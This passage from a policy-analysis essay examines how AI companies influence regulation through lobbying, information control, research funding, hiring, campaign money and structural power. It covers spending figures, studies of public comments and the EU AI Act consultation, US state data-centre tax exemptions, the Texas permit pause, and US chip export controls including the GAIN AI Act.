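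Lobbying should be most productive on reporting and audit rules, where a new definition or a later deadline can save a company a good deal even if the bill passes. It should also matter for preemption, since one clause in a federal bill can cancel laws in dozens of states. But different measures call for different lobbyists. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said "no single playbook" covers AI, which he compared to semiconductors in export control, telecoms or power in infrastructure, defence in procurement and social media in liability.

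Technical information is a separate channel of influence because officials may want it even from a company they distrust. Developers know how they trained their models and what their internal tests found. In nine interviews, experts mentioned information management, in which a company withholds such facts or releases only the flattering ones. One expert gave the example of OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only one expert mentioned the opposite tactic of giving officials more material than they can read.

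A company's private knowledge should give it the most influence over licensing and audits, because the regulator has to judge a model partly on evidence from the company that built it. It should matter little for a tax on revenue, which already appears in the company's accounts. A token tax falls somewhere in between, because the government would depend on the developer's own count of tokens unless it could verify that count.

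One source of this information is the public comments that American agencies invite before issuing a rule or policy document. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI from 10 agencies, and kept 2,664 after dropping duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages. It then used a language model to extract each comment's citations, tested the model's accuracy against a human-labelled set, and compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

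Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other type of organisation, which suggests that companies were not using comments to swamp regulators with evidence. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which may mean that companies leave formal legal arguments to their associations.

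Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. That seems right within limits, but citations are a poor measure of how much information a comment provides. A developer's description of an unpublished test of its own model would score zero, even though it may give the regulator more information than twenty footnotes would. The business category also includes many kinds of companies, so the result doesn't show how frontier developers behave.

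Self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations, with 38 commenters accounting for 55 per cent of it. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues overstate their case when they call the citation gap "clear evidence" that businesses act as issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they prefer. They did not record which policies the comments supported. They also did not measure influence, because many of the consultations have not led to any regulation.

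### Research, jobs and campaign money

Influence through academia came up in ten interviews. Companies give researchers grants, positions and computing power, and officials get studies and experts that appear independent. One former congressional staffer said that companies can support people who already sincerely agree with them. Such a researcher would have written the same paper without the money, but fewer legislators might have heard of it.

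This channel should matter most when the argument depends on a disputed forecast, such as how much investment a levy would drive away or whether a licence would prevent accidents. It also matters for compute allocation. University researchers often depend on companies for the computing power to study large models, so a big public cluster could weaken the companies' influence over research. A developer might oppose the cluster for that reason even if it did not fear new competitors. Advocacy spending targets the public more directly. One expert pointed to a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about beneficial uses of AI.

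When a company hires from government, it pays a salary and gets contacts and knowledge of how an office works. Officials get a possible career in industry, and governments sometimes get technical staff they couldn't otherwise afford, because companies help fund some posts. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French government official who joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for an EU AI Act exemption that would have covered the company.

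The experts disagreed about how much hiring matters at present. Some expected it to matter more once agencies had rules to enforce, when a company's fortunes might depend on how officials interpret a single line of a rule. Hiring should therefore be most useful for licences and for export permits that officials grant case by case. An insider's knowledge is less useful against a tax with a fixed rate.

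Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews. A donor can offer to help a candidate or threaten to help the opponent, and the threat may work before the donor spends anything. According to one expert, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. The industry has since set up super PACs. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that people overestimate this threat, because the evidence that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC swung elections is weak. But a legislator who believes the threat may still change their vote. Campaign money is likely to matter most for levies, licences and preemption, on which legislators vote in public, and least for technical rules that unelected officials write.

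### Structural power

Unlike all these channels, structural power doesn't require the company to do anything. The official's reward is to keep or gain investment, jobs or technology from the company.

A developer's structural power depends on what a law applies to. For example, a developer that planned to spend $400 million a year on computing in a state's data centres would owe $20 million under a 5 per cent levy on that spending. If a neighbouring state had equally cheap electricity and no levy, the developer could move its spending there, and the governor might drop the idea without any lobbying. If the state instead taxed sales to its residents, the developer would owe the same amount wherever it built. It could avoid the tax only by giving up those customers, which few companies would do in a state the size of California.

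Structural power should therefore be strongest over levies on things companies can relocate and over subsidies for data centres, where governments bid against one another. It should be weaker over a reporting rule that covers everyone who sells in a large market. A small country has less leverage, because a company loses little by withholding a product from it. Structural power over licensing could be strong or weak. A defence ministry that relies on a developer's models would be reluctant to see a regulator refuse the next one, but a government can also decide that a model is too dangerous to leave unrestricted. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which relays the Financial Times.

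Companies also depend on governments. In PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called the US government "a gigantic potential customer" and a public validator of new technology. A developer that hopes for a large defence contract has reason not to fight the administration.

Structural power is the hardest channel to observe because it may leave no record of a meeting, donation or letter. Researchers could follow states before and after a developer announces an investment, and check whether those states drop levies more often than similar states where nobody invested. This would be better than comparing states that have a large data centre with states that don't, because companies may have chosen states that already opposed regulation.

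### Interviews and news reports as evidence

The interview counts show how often each channel came up after the experts had looked at a list, not how powerful each channel is. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and donations in four, but that does not make agenda-setting nearly four times as effective. The counts also date from early 2024, when one expert said that donations were likely to become important later. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion as less relevant to the United States, and no interviewee brought up investment in legislators' districts, so their results provide almost no evidence about structural power.

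Interviews are useful for explaining how a channel of influence works, which outsiders often can't see. But an expert who watched a lobbyist meet a senator still doesn't know how the senator would have voted without the meeting. The questions were also about AI policy in general, so the answers can't be broken down by type of regulation, such as taxes, licences and reporting rules.

The experts' views on what companies want are more informative. Most were worried about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, and the other said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training runs cost billions of dollars. This is some evidence against the prediction that established developers will welcome a licence to keep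 out newcomers, though no developer was there to give its own view.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the channels of industry influence from news coverage. They drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee), market influence, elusion of law, and influence over discourse and knowledge. They then applied it to 100 articles, 25 of them chosen at random from a set that experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

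Two members of the team coded each article independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They recorded 249 instances. The most common category was influence over discourse, followed by elusion of law. Coders found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 per cent of articles and misinterpreting them in 14 per cent. The most frequent argument in the coverage, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent.

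The frequencies depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. For hiring between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The experts had selected articles about regulation and capture, so higher figures are expected, and neither sample measures how often companies lobby. The coding was also difficult. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

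The cases mostly show that a company tried to influence policy, for example by lobbying a minister, or had a chance to, for example when an official took a job in industry. A company that breaks a privacy law may do serious harm without influencing any rule, unless the government then relaxes the law or stops enforcing it. The mechanism that comes closest to influence is "government adopting industry framing", but a minister may talk about competitiveness because she already believed in it. The taxonomy also misses unspoken pressure. One coder labelled Mistral's partnership with a German defence start-up as economic coercion, but the team limited the label to explicit threats and dropped the case.

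Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure the causal effect of these mechanisms on regulation. They nevertheless conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". News stories rarely contain enough evidence to meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter test for capture. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for in a particular case.

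### Spending

The simplest way to measure influence is to add up what companies spend. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying and the two developers under the lobbying law's, so Nvidia's figure is not strictly comparable with theirs.

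Even so, Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending has risen about fortyfold since 2023, the year it first registered to lobby. It spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older companies still spend more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, though on many subjects besides AI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), citing The Verge.

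None of these tallies divides the money by type of regulation, such as levies, licences or reporting rules. The federal filings alone don't make this possible, because each company reports only a quarterly total and a list of topics. Anthropic's latest list includes export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data-centre developers bear their electricity costs. OpenAI's includes copyright, safety oversight and cybersecurity assessments of frontier models. A researcher can count how often each type of measure appears, but a topic that took one phone call counts the same as one that took three months. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a listed topic also doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a provision.

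Lobbying spending measures effort, not influence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, lists federal rules on releasing new models among the main lobbying issues, after the government's action against Fable. Fakti.bg reports that the companies had also failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state AI regulation. If companies spend more because regulation threatens them, high spending may be a sign of weakness. The totals also omit structural power, research grants and campaign money.

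### Getting what they asked for

A second method compares what a company asked for with what the government did. This requires good data on preferences. For the EU's AI Act, the best data are in *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), which uses the European Commission's 2020 public consultation, held a year before the Commission proposed the act. Of the 1,216 submissions, the paper analyses the 505 from identifiable organisations in the EU.

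Respondents had rated six concerns about AI, such as safety risks and discrimination, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They had rated six possible legal requirements on the same scale: rules on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and estimated the typical score for each type of organisation.

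| Type of organisation | Submissions | Concern about AI | Strictness wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental and consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted the least strict rules, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies and their associations seemed less worried about AI than other businesses, though the evidence for this was weak. They wanted about equally strict rules, scoring 4.06 against 4.22 for other businesses, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Businesses differed more from everyone else in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Their predicted score fell from about 4.4 where the sector was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest.

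Tallberg and colleagues found a similar gap between business and other groups when they analysed each of the six requirements separately. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the kind of measure matters, because all six are regulatory policy in Lowi's sense, and the questionnaire did not cover taxes, licences or the allocation of compute. Average scores can also be high even when there is firm opposition to a particular design. The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, told the Commission that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

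These are preferences, and Tallberg and colleagues don't claim to measure influence. To measure it, a researcher would have to score the final act on the same questions and see whose preferences it matched most closely. Even a close match with a company's preferences wouldn't prove influence, because the government could have already agreed with the company.

The American AI Action Plan shows how easily a study of attainment could overstate industry influence. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI, and in February the White House asked the public what the plan should contain. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) classified the 10,068 published responses with a language model and analysed 45 of them closely. It found that industry broadly favoured light regulation and federal preemption. A study of attainment would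 credit companies with any light-touch policy in the plan, although the president had chosen that direction before they responded.

A study of preference attainment would also have to decide whose preferences to count. Carvão and colleagues found that frontier laboratories and internet platforms mostly wanted speed and deregulation, while older suppliers of business software more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Anthropic was an exception in arguing for safety. If the government adopted a testing requirement, Anthropic might get what it wanted while most of the industry did not. Measuring attainment also leaves out the influence of a company that only prevented a stricter rule.

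### Following the text

The third method is to compare successive drafts of a measure and match each change to a request. This gives much better evidence about particular clauses, such as the audit duty that California's legislature removed from SB 53. A match still doesn't prove influence, as the Northgate example showed. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, so a researcher who has only the public letters may match changes to the wrong requests.

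An agency's citation of a public comment is not a reliable measure of the comment's influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules that agencies issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, and Love argues that they do so partly to build a record that will survive in court.

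The largest error comes from measures that have no successive drafts. For example, a developer might spend $2 million fighting a levy and $200,000 on a reporting bill. The levy dies in committee because the governor had always opposed it. The reporting bill passes with two of the three changes the developer requested, and legislators would have made neither without its lobbying. Judged by spending, the developer's influence was mainly over the levy. Judged by attainment, it scores 100% on the levy and two out of three on the reporting bill. Only tracing gives the correct result, which is that the developer's lobbying led to no changes to the levy and two to the reporting bill.

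But if the governor had dropped the levy because she feared losing the developer's data centre, tracing would produce the same result, and that result would be wrong. Reporting bills tend to survive long enough to collect amendments, while levies and licences may die early or never become bills. A researcher who relied on drafts would therefore find industry influence concentrated in reporting rules, partly because reporting rules leave more drafts to study. To compare measures fairly, researchers have to start with the first serious proposal for each one, include proposals that never became bills, and look for evidence of why officials abandoned them.

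## Who shapes the allocation of compute?

Governments allocate compute either by expanding access to it, through free computing time, tax exemptions for data centres and quick permits, or by ordering its owners to sell to some buyers before others, or not to sell at all. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that both are feasible because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. A few companies also dominate several steps in making chips, which makes compute easier to control. Because of this concentration, officials who want to allocate compute usually need the cooperation of a company that owns or sells it.

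Gifts began as quiet deals with one firm or district at a time, as Lowi's theory predicts. Lowi associated open conflict between organised groups with commands, but by 2026 one kind of gift, tax exemptions for data centres, was among the most disputed subjects in several state capitals.

### Free computing time for researchers

The main American programme of public research compute is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It serves researchers at universities, non-profits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. Federal agencies and private partners supply the computing. GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the private partners. Voltage Park, a smaller partner, provides computing time and staff who help match researchers with suitable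 machines.

By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads it. That month, NSF announced a permanent operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF had offered a single award of $35 million for the job, according to a funding notice, NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre will coordinate suppliers and support users, so NAIRR will still depend on other organisations' hardware. An NSF official called the contributions of private and agency partners "critical".

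The suppliers get credit for a public service, and they probably gain future customers, since a student who learns on one company's system may later pay to use it. A less obvious gain is that researchers still depend on them, because part of what NAIRR hands out is the companies' own computing time. This may be why OpenAI is a partner and not an opponent, as Wilson's theory would predict.

Britain has bought more of its own equipment. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a £225 million government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise built with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Suppliers of such a machine make an ordinary sale, and once it is running they have less control over who uses it than a company that lends computing time.

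California's CalCompute, the public cluster planned in SB 53, would serve start-ups as well as researchers. The bill's sponsors were Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. None of them sells chips or trains frontier models. Advocacy groups therefore organised the push for the cluster, whereas Wilson's client politics would predict that suppliers had asked for it. The bill also imposed safety duties on developers, so a company that opposed SB 53 may have had no objection to CalCompute.

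### Tax exemptions, land and permits

States give data centres much larger sums by exempting their purchases from sales tax. Servers are expensive and wear out quickly, so the exemption is worth more to a data centre than to most businesses.

In some states, companies clearly asked for the tax exemptions. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026) reports that Switch, a data-centre developer, lobbied so heavily for the exemption Georgia's legislature passed in 2018 that it became known as the "Switch bill". Switch then built a large campus near Atlanta. Isthmus' *How Wisconsin’s data center tax break came to be* reports that 15 organisations hired 59 lobbyists to push for an exemption in Wisconsin in 2023. The organisations were Microsoft, the Wisconsin Technology Council and utilities, which sell electricity to data centres. Their lobbyists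 included two former Republican speakers of the state assembly and a former Democratic leader of the state senate.

The Wisconsin case is close to Lowi's picture of distributive politics. A bill to create the exemption had passed the assembly 60 to 34, but the senate had not held a hearing on its version. A day after the assembly vote, the Republican leaders of the budget committee put the exemption into a motion with 13 other items, including $120 million for private schools and $20 million for oral health care. The committee passed the whole package on a party-line vote. The legislature's budget summary listed the cost of the exemption as unknown.

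Neither of these two accounts mentions specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These developers may still benefit if cheaper data centres lower what they pay for computing. But lobbying by Switch or a Wisconsin utility is not evidence that frontier developers have influence, even when the result helps them.

Elsewhere, companies may have received data center tax exemptions without asking for them. Virginia's legislature created its exemption after the 2008 crash to attract the industry, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. Thirty-seven states now have some form of exemption, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. Structural power could explain some of these exemptions, if governors believe companies will build in whichever state taxes them least.

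That belief may be wrong. A state audit by the University of Georgia found that about 70 per cent of data-centre construction in Georgia would have happened without the exemption. Bloomberg Government puts the exemption's expected cost for the next fiscal year at $625 million. If the tax savings were spread evenly across projects, roughly $440 million of that would go to projects that companies would have built anyway.

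The tax breaks can also be generous relative to the number of jobs required. In Texas, a company that invests $500 million in a data centre and creates 40 jobs pays none of the state's 6.25 per cent sales tax on the centre's equipment and electricity for 20 years. If it spent all $500 million on exempt goods, it would save $31.25 million, or about $780,000 per required job, not counting savings on replacement equipment and electricity.

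Pennsylvania first offered a refund, capped at $5 million a year statewide. Companies paid the tax and then claimed it back, so officials could see what the programme cost. In 2021, the state replaced the refund with an exemption, and WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (2026) reports that the state now has no direct way to track the lost revenue. In these five states, the later figures are either far above the early ones or have no early estimate to compare with.

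| State | Early figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $14.6 million for 2014–15 | $3.3 billion for 2028–29 | National Law Review |
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million in the next fiscal year | Bloomberg Government |
| Ohio | $136 million, the original estimate | $1.6 billion in 2025 | WPSU |
| Pennsylvania | Cap of $5 million a year from 2017 | $1.9 billion over seven years from 2024–25 | WPSU |
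| Wisconsin | Unknown in 2023 | $1.5 billion on building four data centres, and perhaps $369 million a year on electricity | Isthmus |

Permits are harder to price because the company gains time. In November 2024, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an order to speed up state approvals. One of the first projects in the programme was a 1,300-acre data-centre site owned by the developer NorthPoint, whose vice president attended the signing. Amazon later turned out to be the user. An organiser for the campaign group Food and Water Watch told WPSU that the programme let the developer bypass local approval. NorthPoint's presence at the ceremony shows that it had access to the governor, but not that it proposed the programme.

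Local governments usually decide what can be built on a piece of land. Prologis, a property company, asked Coweta County in Georgia to rezone more than 800 acres from rural conservation to industrial use for a $17 billion campus called Project Sail. The company said the campus would bring the county $100 million a year in tax revenue and employ 270 people. Rezoning costs the county almost nothing, but the neighbours bear the effects of the development.

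### When the costs became visible

The quiet bargaining over exemptions lasted for years and then broke down. Their rising cost is part of the reason, but it is unlikely to be the main one. Georgia's exemption cost each of its roughly 11 million residents less than $1 in 2020 and will cost each about $57 in the next fiscal year. By Olson's reasoning, most people would not organise over $57 that they might never get back.

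People at the Coweta County commissioners' meeting in March 2026 talked about noise, water, power bills and the loss of countryside. They had an online group with nearly 5,000 members. The cost of the subsidy was spread widely, but the burden of the buildings it supported was concentrated on people who lived nearby, who organised. State senator Matt Brass, who had voted for the exemption in 2018 and lived down the road from the site, told Bloomberg Government that local opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue". He led a bill to end the exemption for future projects, which passed the Georgia senate that month.

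In November 2026, voters in 13 states decided at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres, and majorities favoured tighter limits in nearly all of them, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). In Wisconsin, both candidates for governor called for repealing the tax exemption for data centres that legislators had put into the budget three years earlier.

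Some data center tax exemptions survived. Arizona's budget froze the state's exemption through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). Illinois legislators failed to act in their spring session, so Governor JB Pritzker put future tax breaks on hold (Raju, *Future data center tax breaks on hold*, 2026). Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on new exemptions, according to the National Taxpayers Union. On 30 November, Washington's governor said he would propose ending his state's tax breaks in the next budget (Adlin, *Wash. Gov. Aims To End Data Center Tax Breaks, Forbid NDAs*, 2026).

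Other attempts to limit data centres or their tax breaks failed. In 2024, Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a two-year pause in Georgia's tax exemption for data centres, saying it would undermine investments companies had already made. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a temporary limit on some large data centres, and the legislature sustained her veto, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Virginia's exemption was worth $1.6 billion in its latest fiscal year, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). Senators there held up the budget until the final week to try to repeal the exemption, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. They settled for a new charge on data centres' electricity, and the exemption is still due to last until 2035.

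Governors made many of these decisions on both sides, which is typical of redistributive policy in Lowi's scheme. Yet the text of most of the exemptions hadn't changed. This supports Kellow's point about framing. Classifying an exemption by its text would therefore have predicted the politics of 2018 quite well but the politics of 2026 badly.

### The Texas pause

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, said in April 2026 that large users needing about 410 gigawatts were waiting to connect. Data centres made up 87 per cent of this. The queue was roughly 63 gigawatts in late 2024.

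On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT, the grid operator, and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre that wanted to connect, and he halted approvals until the audits were finished (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, and Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026). Industry leaders praised the audit. Developers with financing and customers may have hoped it would clear speculative projects out of the queue. Policy analysts doubted it would slow growth much (Cobler, *Data center audit lacks specifics*, 2026).

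On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. The Houston Chronicle compared permit records with satellite images of 14 projects and found that construction had continued at at least six, according to the newspaper's report, quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers used permits that the pause didn't cover, and others had no active permit. The operators said they had complied with the regulator's orders.

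Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Ten days later, his office told the regulator to start issuing permits again. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. Abbott had made grid approvals wait for the audit, and ERCOT planned to present its findings on 10 December, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The permit pause, at least, was a weak restriction that lasted less than two months.

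The tax exemption is in more danger. On 9 November, Texas legislators filed at least five bills to repeal it, and by that evening 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed on to one of them, SB 293. If the exemption were repealed, a new campus that bought $1 billion of equipment would owe $62.5 million in state sales tax. HB 167, a House bill, would let the 138 data centres that already have the exemption keep it until their terms run out, while SB 293, as its author has described it, would end their exemption at once.

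Lobbying could still make a large difference to whether existing data centres keep their exemptions, because companies may find it easier to protect these than to defeat repeal altogether. Georgia's repeal bill also applied only to future projects. There is a reasonable case for sparing existing data centres, since their owners invested on the promise of an exemption, but doing so leaves established companies with a tax advantage over newcomers for up to 20 years. Washington's legislature took the opposite approach in early 2026, with a bill that kept the exemption for new data centres and removed it when existing ones replaced or upgraded their equipment. Fortune (2026) put the state's gain at $83 million in the first year.

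### Controls on exports to China

Export controls let a government decide who can buy compute. The United States introduced them for advanced AI chips in 2022 to limit China's ability to develop AI for military and other purposes. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer. Since November 2023, it has also needed one to sell to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

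For several years the department presumed that it would refuse such licences. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A January 2026 rule implemented this by moving the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips.

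Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists several conditions in the rule. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures to comply with export rules. Sales of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. The US government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

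Case-by-case review gives a company reason to court the officials who decide, as Hall and Nelson's theory suggests. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. Kessler's reported pressure doesn't prove that Nvidia asked for it, since he was also carrying out the president's policy.

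Nvidia also gained less from its success in Washington than the approvals suggest, because China restricted imports of the H200 to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November, it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

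As of early December 2026, an American company may apply to sell chips like the H200 to China but may not sell Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips there. Since 16 November, the US government has also used an interim rule to try to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

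### Domestic buyers first: the GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to certify that they had met American demand before they could get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* describes this as a right of first refusal for American customers. The requirement would also have covered older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits.

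Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, urged senators to include the bill in that year's defence act. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that chips were scarce worldwide, so every advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans couldn't use. A sale to China does take a chip from an American buyer if factories cannot make more, but it may not if American buyers already have all the chips they can power, or if foreign sales pay for more factories.

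Huang told reporters that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States, and Nvidia used the phrase "doomer science fiction" in attacking it, according to Gizmodo. Two of Nvidia's biggest customers supported the bill. Microsoft did so publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, and Amazon declined to comment. Meta and Google took no position. Anthropic signalled its support, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*.

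Lowi and Wilson would both have predicted a conflict between chip makers and large domestic buyers, and that is mostly what happened. Google's silence isn't surprising, because it both designs and buys chips. Amazon may have kept its support private to avoid offending a supplier it depended on. The cloud companies had a second reason to support the bill. One clause, according to investingLive (2025), would have let "trusted entities" export chips without individual licences, and this would have made it easier for these companies to equip their data centres abroad. Anthropic needs large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so it stood to gain in both respects, though it may also have supported the bill on security grounds.

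On 9 October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The House version did not include it, and negotiators left it out of the final version. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* treats this as a victory for Nvidia, and TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* notes that Huang had met Trump shortly before to argue against the measure. Banks later claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act.

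It is less clear that Nvidia's lobbying changed the outcome. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that by September 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks was already urging Republican senators to drop the measure. The administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets and feared that the bill would conflict with its deals with China. Nvidia may have helped create that policy, strengthened it, or lobbied a government that already agreed with the company. Huang's access to Trump makes the first two more plausible than they would be for most companies, but the timing of one meeting can't show which of the three happened.

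Some of the bill's content survived in a January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that selling to China would not delay any existing or new American order for advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026). This is close to what Banks wanted. But the Commerce Department can change a rule more easily than a statute, and the same rule permitted sales that the department would previously have refused by default. If Nvidia's lobbying did defeat the bill, the company avoided a duty set by Congress and instead accepted a condition on sales it wanted to make.

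A year later, Nvidia was in a much weaker position. Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, according to Lau and colleagues. The scandal increased support in both parties for tougher controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the new defence act.

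According to Eastland, Banks's AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe the ban as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a means of tracking their location or monitoring inventories, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. None of these bills was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

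The comparison is imperfect because an outright ban differs from priority for domestic buyers. But since both are commands that restrict the same company's sales to the same country, the type of policy can't explain why Congress dropped one and nearly passed the other within a year. Public attention to Nvidia probably explains a good part of the change.

### Owning the hardware and the knowledge

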